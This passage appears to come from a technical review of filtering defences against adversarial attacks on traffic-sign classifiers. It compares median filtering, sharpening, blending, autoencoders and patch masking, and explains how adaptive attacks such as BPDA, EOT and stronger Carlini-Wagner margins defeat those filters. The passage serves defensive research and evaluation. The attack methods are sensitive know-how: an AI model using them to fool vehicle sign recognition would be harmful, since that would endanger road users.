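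The detail that super-resolution adds may not be the main reason it works. On a separate set of 1,000 images, plain enlargement by repeating each pixel raised accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.3% to 82.5%, and super-resolution raised it to 90.5%. Enlarging the image alone seems to disrupt a perturbation computed for the original size. Too much enlargement is harmful, however. At four times the width and height, accuracy was 59.2% even on clean images, and the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered it only slightly further, to 58.9%.

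Later tests of the same pair gave much lower figures. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the pair with their own learned defence in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, and Niu and colleagues included it in their comparison. The table shows FGSM results on ResNet-family networks. Zhang and colleagues appear to have limited the perturbation to 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

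| Test | ε in grey levels | Attacked, no processing | Attacked, both steps | Clean, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2 | 12.2% | 86.1% | 93.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet50V2 | about 2.6 | 17.8% | 48.6% | 62.8% |
| Niu and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 2 | 11.0% | 31.8% | 74.2% |

Mustafa and colleagues preselected their images, which explains some of the gap in the last two columns, but not a difference as large as 86% versus 32%. The strength of the attack doesn't explain it either, since FGSM did similar damage to the unprotected networks. File handling is one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues noticed that saving attacked images and loading them again made classifiers notably more accurate. They skipped that step in their tests, and suggest this may be why other defences did worse than their developers had reported.

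The benefit of combining the steps is more reliable than the absolute figures. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, using both steps beat super-resolution alone in 19 of 21 combinations of network and attack, though never by more than 4.3 points. Both exceptions involved ResNet50V2.

An attacker who knows about the two steps can largely defeat them. In Mustafa and colleagues' own test, accuracy under a many-step attack at ε = 16 fell from 90.1% to 30.7% when the attacker had full knowledge of the processing.

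### Sharpening on its own

Liang and Pun sharpen images before any attack. Their formula adds a multiple of the image's Laplacian, which measures how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours. With the standard 3 × 3 kernel, the Laplacian equals 9 times the difference between the pixel and its local average, so their strengths of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to λ = 0.9 and λ = 2.25 in the formula above.

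The attacker then computes a perturbation for the sharpened picture on one network and tries it on others. Sharpening lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks by 12.7 points on average, with perturbation limits from 4 to 16 grey levels. For targeted attacks, the success rate fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points at the lower strength and 1.5 points at the higher one.

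These results do not apply to sharpening an image that has already been perturbed. Liang and Pun strengthen the picture before it is perturbed, whereas a sharpening filter in front of a classifier strengthens the perturbation along with the picture. Their method suits photographs that an owner stores or sends, but it cannot help a car whose camera photographs a sign that already has stickers on it.

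Sharpening can also cause errors with no attacker involved. Yang and Yao (2023), in *The Investigation on Adversarial Attacks of Adversarial Samples Generated by Filter Effects*, sharpened clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell from 74% to 15% for a ResNet, from 79% to 22% for a VGG network, and from 65% to 51% for LeNet, a much smaller network.

Those figures are weak evidence of how sharpening affects accuracy. Yang and Yao do not report how strong their filters were, and blurring, smoothing and sharpening all reduced the ResNet's accuracy to between 13% and 15%. Such different filters would rarely have the same effect, so an error in preparing the images, such as a wrong pixel scale, could be responsible. On handwritten digits, LeNet kept its 98% accuracy after sharpening, while VGG fell from 99% to 20%. The experiment is still a reason to measure clean accuracy after sharpening instead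 of assuming that a sharper image is easier to classify.

### Blending pictures or averaging predictions

*Mixup Inference* (2019) describes the nearest published use of pixel blending as a defence. It blends the received image with other, clean images:

blended = λx + (1 − λ)xₛ

Here λ is the weight on the received image and xₛ is a randomly chosen clean picture. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) explains that the method repeats the blend with several clean pictures and averages the predictions. An equal blend halves the perturbation, and the clean picture adds none, whereas a filtered copy of the received image still contains some. But the blend also halves the contrast of the object and lays another object over it. The method is therefore meant for networks trained on such mixtures, and an ordinary sign classifier has not been trained on them.

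Another option is to average the classifier's outputs instead of blending the pictures. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) does this with two networks, one accurate but easy to fool and the other robust but less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mixture labelled 85.21% of images correctly when they were clean and 38.72% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was ten points higher than any other model then listed on RobustBench.

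The mixture works because the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Its correct answer on an attacked image can therefore outweigh the accurate network's error. When the robust network misclassifies a clean image, its confidence is lower, so the accurate network's answer outweighs it.

The same idea would work with one classifier run on both the received image and the filtered one. In the earlier example of an attacked deer, the network labels the image a truck with 90% probability before filtering and a deer with 80% after it. An equal average gives 55% for "truck" and 45% for "deer", which is still the wrong label. The average gives the right label only if the received image gets less than about 43% of the weight. Averaging the outputs doubles the classifier's computation, but it keeps the perturbation out of the filtered picture. This method would need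 its own test, because an ordinary classifier may give a filtered image the wrong label with high confidence, unlike Bai and colleagues' robust network.

The weight can also change from image to image. Bai and colleagues train a third network to detect attacks, and give the robust classifier more weight when that network's output indicates a likely attack. A filter chain could set α in the same way, near 1 for images that look clean and near 0 for suspicious ones.

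### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test median filtering, sharpening and blending together, on traffic signs or any other images. Broad comparisons omit these steps. *FenceBox* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 kinds of processing, including compression, distortion and added noise, but not median filtering, sharpening or blending with the received image. On sharpening attacked images, Liang and Pun cite only the super-resolution work and a 2023 paper on edge enhancement.

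Results for other pairs show that how well two operations work together can't be predicted from how well each works alone. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) reports that JPEG compression and rescaling worked better together than either did alone. The pair corrected 89.91% of attacked images and spoiled 1.88% of normal ones, though an image counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports a bigger difference on another problem, training data deliberately blurred to make it useless. Random sharpening and frequency filtering did poorly separately but very well together.

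A controlled test, or ablation, would compare every combination of the three steps on the same signs. M is the median filter and S is sharpening.

| Steps | Image the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| None, or blending alone | x |
| Median | M(x) |
| Sharpening | S(x) |
| Median, sharpening | S(M(x)) |
| Median, blending | αx + (1 − α)M(x) |
| Sharpening, blending | αx + (1 − α)S(x) |
| All three | αx + (1 − α)S(M(x)) |

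Eight combinations reduce to seven because blending an image with itself changes nothing. Sharpening followed by blending is equivalent to weaker sharpening, with (1 − α)λ in place of λ, unless pixel values reach the ends of their range.

The researcher would choose the window size, λ and α on separate images, then run each combination once on clean GTSRB signs and on signs attacked with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner L2 and an L0 method. The test needs the L0 attack because blending should do the most harm there. The results should include clean accuracy, robust accuracy and recovery rate, broken down by the size of the sign in pixels. A second round would recompute every attack against the complete chain.

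Detecting a small difference in recovery rate between two chains takes many images. If the chains disagree on 10% of the flipped signs, the researcher needs about 2,000 flipped signs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points.

The test also needs to compare the full chain with a gentler median filter, such as one with a smaller window. Sharpening and blending both move the filtered image back towards the one received, and a weaker filter also keeps the image closer to the one received. The two extra steps are worth having only if the full chain restores more labels than the gentler filter at the same clean accuracy.

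## Filtering tested on traffic-sign classifiers

Researchers have tested most of the simpler corrections on traffic signs, usually one at a time. Filters removed some faint, dense perturbations well, but they often made the classifier less accurate when the sign was altered by stickers, shadows or patches of light.

### Averaging filters on German signs

*FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) tested averaging filters placed in front of a GTSRB classifier with five convolutional layers. The attacks were FGSM, BIM and L-BFGS, the method from Szegedy and colleagues' original paper. Each attack targeted five errors: reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit, 30 km/h as 80, no entry as 60, a left turn as a right turn, and a right turn as a left turn. All three attacks caused all five errors when the image went straight to the network. The filters undid these static attacks, though BIM required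 stronger smoothing than the other two.

The filters averaged over 4 to 64 neighbouring pixels, or over a radius of 1 to 5 pixels. Accuracy rose with filter size up to about 32 neighbours or a radius of 3 (the paper also gives 4). Larger filters reduced accuracy because they blurred away features that distinguish one sign from another. The two limits roughly agree, since a disc of radius 3 contains 29 pixels.

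Khalid and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right label is among the network's five most likely. This is lenient for traffic signs, because a network that ranked the correct "30 km/h" label fifth, behind four other speed limits, would still score as correct. Top-5 accuracy dropped by about 10% with the noise and a weak filter, but this figure combines the harm from both. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often filtering restores the right answer or how much accuracy is lost to the filter itself.

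Their second experiment made the attack aware of the filter:

1. Compute a perturbation with one of the three ordinary attacks and add it to the sign.
2. Pass the image through the filter and the classifier.
3. Compare the resulting class probabilities with those the classifier gives when the image skips the filter.
4. Adjust the perturbation to shrink the difference, and repeat.

The filters no longer neutralised the attack, and the network gave the wrong labels with only slightly less confidence. As printed, the formula for step 3 subtracts one sum of the top five probabilities from another. Both sums are close to 1 whenever the network is confident, even if the labels differ, so the formula can't fully explain how the search worked. The result is still plausible, because averaging is a linear operation that an attacker can easily include in the gradient calculation.

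Averaging worked in static tests, but a median filter may not work as well. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (2021) compares the two on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. With ResNet-50 under BIM, a 5 × 5 Gaussian blur brought accuracy to 77%, while a 3 × 3 median brought it to only 19%. Under DeepFool, accuracy was 89% with the blur and 81% with the median. The blur's larger window may explain part of the gap, but averaging is also better than a median at cancelling dense shifts like BIM's.

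The median filter works better against sparse attacks than against denser ones, on traffic signs as well as photographs. Filters designed for impulse noise (isolated bright or dark dots) protect GTSRB classifiers well against sparse perturbations without significantly reducing accuracy on clean images.

### Bold shapes and thin digits

Traffic signs should survive smoothing better than photographs do, because they consist mostly of flat areas and clean edges, which a 3 × 3 median filter leaves almost unchanged. Classifying a photograph of a dog depends more on fur and other fine texture, which the filter weakens.

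The measured losses partly support this. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested a 3 × 3 median filter on four networks. Clean accuracy changed by between +0.3 and −1.1 points on 16 classes of LISA signs, and fell by 2.6 to 5.3 points on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 7.6 points with the same window. However, these experiments used different networks, and the ImageNet results conflict. In the contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe, Berdibekov reported that median filtering did not reduce clean ImageNet accuracy, and suggested that many ImageNet pictures had already been through such a filter.

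Median filtering damages the digits on a speed-limit sign more easily than the rest of the sign. Suppose a digit's stroke is 6% as wide as the sign. On a sign 100 pixels wide, the stroke is 6 pixels wide and a 3 × 3 median keeps it. At 32 pixels, the stroke is about 2 pixels wide, and the filter keeps the straight parts but trims ends and corners. At 15 pixels, the size of the smallest GTSRB images, the stroke is about one pixel wide and the filter mostly erases it. The red ring and round outline remain, so the result still looks like a speed limit, but perhaps not like any particular one, because some digits differ by only one or two short strokes, as 5 does from 6 and 3 does from 8.

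Most systems enlarge small crops to a fixed size before classifying them, and a filter is gentler when applied after this step. If a 15-pixel crop is first enlarged to 32 pixels, the filter is much gentler than on the original crop, because a 3 × 3 window covers only about 1.4 of the original pixels in each direction.

### A median filter against stickers and shadows

MohajerAnsari and colleagues also tested the median filter against three physical-style attacks. One darkens a polygon on the sign to imitate a shadow, one adds a patch of light, and the third is RP2, the sticker attack. They computed every attack on a separate, fixed network and kept the images static, so the attacks had to transfer to the classifiers being tested. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from switching on the filter.

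| Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, unattacked | −4.8 | −5.3 | −3.4 | −2.6 |
| GTSRB, light | −7.5 | −7.3 | −6.9 | −2.5 |
| GTSRB, shadow | −12.8 | −12.8 | −9.7 | −5.8 |
| GTSRB, stickers | −5.8 | −9.4 | +1.1 | +7.4 |
| LISA, unattacked | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| LISA, light | −4.2 | −9.4 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| LISA, shadow | −9.3 | −7.9 | −2.2 | +1.8 |
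| LISA, stickers | −2.7 | −5.6 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

The filter lowered accuracy in 21 of the 24 attacked cases. It can't remove a shadow that covers a large area, so it only blurs the image. The blurring usually lowers accuracy more on attacked images than on clean ones, probably because the attack has already reduced the right label's lead over the others. The filter does best with the last network on GTSRB stickers, where it lowers accuracy by 2.6 points on clean signs and raises it by 7.4 points on attacked ones. Even there, it improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 26% of the signs.

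The direction of these results is more reliable than their exact values. Several entries for another filter, histogram equalisation, show changes of 0.001 points, which is less than the 0.008 points that a single image accounts for in GTSRB's 12,630-image test set.

JPEG compression lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average over the 24 attacked cases, compared with about 5 for the median filter. The effect of JPEG compression depended heavily on the network. Against stickers on GTSRB, it raised accuracy by 8.7 points with ResNet-18 but lowered it by 9.0 with Swin-T. The paper's own method, which trains the network to match written descriptions of each sign and uses no filter, improved accuracy in all 24 attacked cases, by up to 13.2 points.

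Filters also work poorly against objects that a system wrongly detects as signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make artwork that detectors mistake for a traffic sign. On the detector YOLO v5, median blur, non-local means, JPEG and added noise partly reduced the attack's success, but only when applied at high strength. Rounding the pixel values did not help. Among tools that find and remove suspicious patches, the most effective, NutNet, cut the attack's success to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. With the gentlest, NAPGuard, the system still detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack's success rate was 83%.

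### Blurring inside the network

A sticker is too large for a small filter to remove from the image, but its effect inside the network may be easier to smooth out. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) compared the frequencies in images of a clean stop sign and one with RP2 stickers and saw no clear difference. But in the feature maps, the grids of numbers that the network's first layer produces, the stickers caused sharp spikes, mostly at high frequencies. The spikes keep their position on the sign, so blurring the maps can average them with the surrounding values before later layers process them.

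They tested this on 40 stop-sign images from Eykholt and colleagues, using a small network trained on 18 LISA classes. The attack was static, meaning they computed the stickers on the plain network and then added a blur.

| Blur | Unattacked signs labelled correctly | Labels changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| 3 × 3 on the image | 100% | 87.5% |
| 5 × 5 on the image | 100% | 67.5% |
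| 3 × 3 on the feature maps | 100% | 65% |
| 5 × 5 on the feature maps | 87.5% | 17.5% |

The attack made the classifier misread 36 of the 40 signs. If the other four stayed correct after blurring, the 3 × 3 blur on the image corrected one of the 36 and the 5 × 5 blur corrected nine (25%). Blurring the feature maps worked much better at 5 × 5, but it also made the classifier misread five clean stop signs. Comparing blurs of the same window size slightly favours the feature maps, because each number in them already summarises a small area of the image.

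Filtering deeper layers reduced accuracy. Raju and Lipasti suggest that those layers normally carry high-frequency information that the network needs.

To recover the lost accuracy, they trained networks to produce smooth feature maps in the first place. The best version penalised total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring values. Its clean accuracy on the whole test set was 85.6%, compared with 91% for the plain network. They recomputed the stickers for each network, and with the attacker's best target label, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the plain network and 17.5% on the smooth one. When they added the same penalty to the attacker's search, the success rate on the smooth network rose to 20%.

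They call this 20% a cap, which is too strong. The adapted attack's perturbations were about a fifth as large as the ordinary attack's, so its extra penalty may have held it back. On a second smooth network, the adapted attack even did worse than the ordinary one, succeeding 25% of the time compared with 30%. A well-designed adaptive attack should at least match the attack it replaces. The adapted attack was more effective against another design, where it raised the success rate from 10% to 47.5%.

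PGD at 8/255, an attack that can change every pixel, succeeded 100% of the time against all the versions of the networks tested. Raju and Lipasti conclude that a defence has to suit a particular kind of attack.

### Cropping, voting and reading the text

Khan, Chowdhury and Khan (2022), in *A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers*, combined image processing with two networks and a text reader. They used 18 LISA classes and 1,451 test images. The system works in stages:

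1. Inception v3 labels the sign, while a separate program looks for words or numbers on it.
2. If the text matches a known sign, the system uses the label that the text indicates, even if Inception v3 disagrees.
3. If there is no usable text, the system cuts 8 random crops for Inception v3 and 10 for a second network, ResNet-152. It enlarges each crop to full size and classifies it.
4. The most common of the 18 labels wins.

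The table shows accuracy in per cent. FGSM, PGD and MIM used a limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. MIM is a version of BIM that keeps some of its earlier direction at each step.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | MIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 88 | 76 | 23 | 24 | 87 |
| 4-bit rounding | 98 | 75 | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Pure black and white | 98 | 66 | 56 | 57 | 67 |
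| Random crops of Inception v3's image | 99 | 84 | 53 | 58 | 89 |
| Full hybrid | 99 | 89 | 87 | 87 | 89 |

The hybrid system averages 88% accuracy under attack and loses no accuracy on clean signs. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it scores no higher than random cropping alone. Against PGD, cropping raises accuracy by 50 points, and the text reader and second network, ResNet-152, together add another 29. The tests don't measure those two parts separately, but Khan and colleagues credit the text reader for the gain on signs with words or numbers and ResNet-152 for the gain on other signs.

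The vote favors the defense because the attacker computed every perturbation on Inception v3 alone, while 10 of the 18 votes come from ResNet-152. If those 10 votes agree on the right label, it wins even when every Inception v3 vote is wrong. Some of the improvement therefore comes from perturbations failing to transfer to ResNet-152, not from filtering. The paper calls the attacks white-box, but they were static because they did not account for the crops, the second network or the text reader. An attack on both networks at once would be a much harder test.

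JPEG compression raised accuracy from 13% to 87% under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only from 75% to 76% under FGSM, a contrast similar to the one on photographs. The paper reports 98% accuracy on unattacked signs converted to pure black and white, but this figure is uncertain because the paper says elsewhere that the filter lowers accuracy on unattacked images. If correct, it would be strong evidence that bold shapes are enough to identify the signs.

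The hybrid's remaining errors under PGD again involved digits. It recognised 99% of "speed limit 35" signs but 73% of "speed limit 65" signs, some of which it read as 55. It also had difficulty with signs without text, recognising 64% of roundabout signs.

### Autoencoders and alarms

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Martinović, Mateo Sanguino and colleagues (2025), in *One Possible Path Towards a More Robust Task of Traffic Sign Classification*, trained one to turn attacked GTSRB signs back into clean ones. Their classifier labelled 98.8% of unattacked signs correctly, and static FGSM attacks reduced this to as little as 25.5%. The autoencoder's largest gain was about 10 percentage points under FGSM, at ε = 0.04 (10 grey levels), and about 30 under PGD, at ε = 0.03. The researchers consider the FGSM improvement inadequate for vehicles.

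They also built two attack detectors. The first was an autoencoder that learned to reconstruct only clean signs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an attack. At ε = 0.1 it detected 93.9% of attacked signs, and 94.9% of the signs it flagged had been attacked, but it failed on faint perturbations. The second autoencoder reconstructed the classifier's feature maps instead of the image. It detected 72% to 100% of attacks as ε grew, but its false-alarm rate was about 70%.

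Martinović and colleagues consider that false-alarm rate acceptable because a missed attack could be dangerous. That is hard to defend, since a car can't hand over to a human at seven out of ten ordinary signs. At the faintest level, the detector also flags attacked signs about as often as clean ones, so an alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. If attackers altered 1% of signs, nearly 99% of the alarms would be false even if the detector caught every altered sign.

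Heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the label are even worse at detecting attacks. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026) tests NoiseCAM on GTSRB. This method compares a coarse heat map with a finer one and treats the unexplained remainder as a sign of attack. Under FGSM, it correctly classified only 52% to 53% of images as attacked or unattacked. The share of attacks it caught fell from 45% to 32% as the perturbation grew.

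A simple check of the classifier's confidence detected attacked images better than NoiseCAM did, though neither method restores the correct label. The confidence check ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for NoiseCAM. The paper attributes NoiseCAM's lower score partly to the 32 × 32 pixel images, which leave little detail for a heat map.

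### Hiding patches instead of smoothing them

A median window large enough to remove a 5 × 5 patch from a 32-pixel sign would also remove the digits. Masking avoids this by covering one part of the image at a time and leaving the rest sharp.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing masking method, PatchCleanser, to GTSRB. The method uses 36 overlapping masks of 9 × 9 pixels, arranged so that any 5 × 5 patch falls entirely under at least one. The classifier labels the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. If a mask gives a different label from the majority, the method keeps that mask in place and adds each of the others in turn. It returns the minority label if that label never changes, and the majority label otherwise.

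This method provably returns the right label for any sign whose clean image the classifier labels correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, one mask hides it completely, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean sign under that mask. The resulting label is right and stays right under every second mask. A wrong minority label can't pass the same test, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the right label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition, and it holds for any patch of that size, including one from an adaptive attacker.

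With normally trained networks, the method certified almost no images, and none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test, because a mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits. Each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59% errors, compared with about 3% for a border mask. Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on masked signs, with extra masks near the centre.

| Network and training | Clean, no masking | Clean, with masking | Patch, no masking | Patch, with masking | Certified |
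|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network, masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 70.0% | 80.9% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The "patch" columns come from static attacks computed on the network without masking. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, the full defence scores 5.5 points lower on clean signs and 9.1 points higher under these patches, so it breaks even when about 38% of signs are patched. The certificate is the better argument for the defence, but it covers only a single square patch over 2.4% of the image. MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars that covered about 19% of it. Certifying an image can also take 666 classifications, which is a heavy load for a car.

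### The results side by side

The table gives accuracy unless it states otherwise, and arrows run from no defence to the defence.

| Study and signs | Defence | Attack | Static? | Result under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalid and colleagues, GTSRB | Averaging | L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM | Yes | Five targeted errors undone | No separate figure |
| Khalid and colleagues, GTSRB | Averaging | Filter-aware versions | No | Errors return | No separate figure |
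| MohajerAnsari and colleagues, GTSRB | 3 × 3 median | Shadow | Yes | 5.8 to 12.8 points lower | 2.6 to 5.3 points lower |
| Raju and Lipasti, LISA stop signs | 5 × 5 blur on the image | Stickers | Yes | Labels changed: 90% → 67.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Raju and Lipasti, LISA stop signs | 5 × 5 blur on feature maps | Stickers | Yes | Labels changed: 90% → 17.5% | 100% → 87.5% |
| Khan and colleagues, LISA | Text, crops and voting | PGD | Yes | 8% → 87% | 98% → 99% |
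| Martinović and colleagues, GTSRB | Autoencoder | PGD, ε = 0.03 | Yes | About 30 points higher | 98.8% without it |
| Saxena and colleagues, GTSRB | Masking and retraining, ResNet-50 | One square patch | Yes | 76.6% → 85.7% | 99.2% → 93.7% |
| Saxena and colleagues, GTSRB | Masking and retraining, ResNet-50 | Any patch of that size | No, certified | At least 60.0% | 99.2% → 93.7% |

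## When the attacker knows about the filter

Nearly all the filter results on traffic signs come from static attacks, which don't account for the filter. When Khalid and colleagues adapted the attack to their averaging filters, the classifier again gave wrong labels. Other filters have mostly failed in the same way, because an attacker can treat a fixed filter as another layer of the classifier when computing the perturbation.

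### A filter is one more layer

A filter applies a fixed rule to a set of numbers, as a network layer does, so the filter g and the classifier f form one slightly deeper network, f(g(x)). An attacker who knows the filter can then back-propagate the loss through both to the pixels of the received image.

Suppose the wrong label's lead over the right one is a weighted sum of four pixels, with weights 4, −2, 3 and 1. The filter replaces each of the first two pixels with their average, and each of the last two with theirs. A static attacker looks only at the signs of the original weights and changes the pixels by +8, −8, +8 and +8 grey levels. The filter turns these changes into 0, 0, +8 and +8. An adaptive attacker calculates that the filter gives the first two pixels an effective weight of (4 − 2)/2 = 1 each and the last two a weight of 2 each, and so brightens all four.

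| Perturbation | Lead gained without filter | Lead gained with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Static: +8, −8, +8, +8 | 80 | 32 |
| Adaptive: +8, +8, +8, +8 | 48 | 48 |

If the right label led by 40 before the attack, the filter would restore it under the static attack but not under the adaptive one. The filter still weakens the adaptive attack, reducing the shift in the score from 80 to 48, because neighbouring pixels can no longer push the score in opposite directions.

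A median filter copies one pixel's value from each window, so the whole gradient passes to that pixel. An adaptive attack can follow this gradient to find perturbations that shift neighboring pixels by the same amount, which the filter doesn't remove.

### Filters without a usable gradient

Some filters block back-propagation. Rounding to 4 bits turns a pixel of 120 into 119, and it does the same to 121 and 122. The output doesn't change, so the slope is zero and the attacker gets no direction to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a general way round this, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It uses a smooth stand-in for the filter, but only when working backwards:

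1. Run the real filter and classifier on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the classifier to get a slope for each filtered pixel.
3. Pass these slopes back through the stand-in. The simplest stand-in treats the filter as if it had changed nothing.
4. Adjust the received image slightly and repeat.

If the slope indicates that the pixel at 120 should be brighter, the attack keeps raising its value until it rounds to the next level.

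The simplest stand-in works because a filter's output has to resemble its input, or the classifier would fail on clean images. The stand-in's slopes are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions made the attack many times weaker or completely ineffective. Such an attack targets the stand-in instead of the real system.

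Random filters cause a different problem for the attacker. If the system crops or resizes each image at random, the gradient for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker can instead compute the gradient for several random choices and follow the average. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), is also used in physical attacks to cope with changing views. One defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that attacking a larger set of random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0% with perturbations limited to about 8 grey levels.

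### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides useful gradients without making the classifier harder to fool, so a gradient-based test reports high robust accuracy only because the search failed. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The many-step search should do better, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
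- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds wrong labels where the gradient search found none.
- A larger ε doesn't produce more wrong labels.

One defence they examined shows the second sign. It replaced each pixel value with a row of on/off values and combined this with adversarial training. Its developers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, but perturbations transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%. BPDA cut it to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieved alone.

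These signs apply only to attacks computed through the whole system. In the static tests, FGSM images kept their wrong labels after median filtering more often than BIM images did. This is not evidence of masking, although it resembles the first sign, because neither attack was computed through the filter. Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that no single procedure deals with masking in every setting.

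### Median filters under an adaptive attack

He and colleagues tested the median filter by making it part of the model they attacked. They drew 100 test images from each collection, kept those that the classifier labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest L2 change that produced any wrong label after filtering. They also attacked rounding and the detector that compares predictions before and after filtering. The attack succeeded on every image in every case in the table. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations on pixel values from 0 to 1.

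| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2 × 2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3 × 3 median | 1.29 | – |
| 5 × 5 median | 0.612 | – |
| 3-bit rounding | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | – |
| Detector using rounding and a 2 × 2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the 2 × 2 median filter gave no measurable protection. The attack needed a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it, a difference too small to show that the filter helped the attacker. An L2 size of 0.205 corresponds to a typical change of about one grey level per pixel value. In Xu and colleagues' static tests, the same filter had restored the right label for 83% to 87% of images after a closely related attack.

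On handwritten digits, the 2 × 2 median filter increased the change an attacker needed to make by 14%, but the 5 × 5 median filter reduced it by more than half. This is probably because the 5 × 5 window wears away the digit's strokes, which leaves the filtered image close to the boundary with another label even before the attack. Speed-limit signs have similarly thin strokes, so a larger window could have the same effect on them.

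On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits did force the attacker to make changes more than four times as large on average, but the new average of 0.945 is still only about 4 grey levels per pixel value. Part of the increase probably comes from a weaker attack, because He et al. wrote before BPDA existed. They checked after each step whether the rounded image was misclassified, and restarted the search from random points.

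Their own detector result supports this suspicion. An image gets past the detector only if the classifier gives it nearly the same probabilities before and after rounding, so it usually has to fool the classifier in both forms. That should be at least as hard as fooling the classifier with the rounded form alone, yet the average change was only 0.601. The search against the detector used gradients through the median filter and seems to have found better solutions. The detector even rated the perturbed CIFAR-10 images less suspicious than clean ones, with an average score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

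### A stronger attack can be enough

An attacker may not need to include the filter in the attack's computation. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, attacked Xu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector. They ran the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on the bare classifier, and their only change was to raise κ, the margin by which the wrong label has to win. The table shows how many of the attacks on 100 images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

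| κ | Any wrong label | Average L2 | Next label in the class list | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 0% | 0.368 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 51% | 0.901 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 98% | 1.954 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 100% | 4.713 |

Xu and colleagues had used a margin of κ = 10, so their detector's success against this attack depended on a setting that any attacker can change. With a larger margin, the classifier gives the same wrong label before and after filtering.

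An attacker who doesn't know about the filter can still succeed, but seems to need a larger perturbation. Sharma and Chen needed an average L2 size of 1.416 to get 96% of images past the detector, while He and colleagues' adaptive attack got every image past a similar one with 0.601. The comparison is rough because the two detectors used different filters and thresholds. Sharma and Chen's many-step L∞ attack also reached 100% on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 18 grey levels. On handwritten digits it needed a limit of 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1 to reach 100%, which means little because a change that large can erase the digit.

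### JPEG and other transformations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two used adversarial training.

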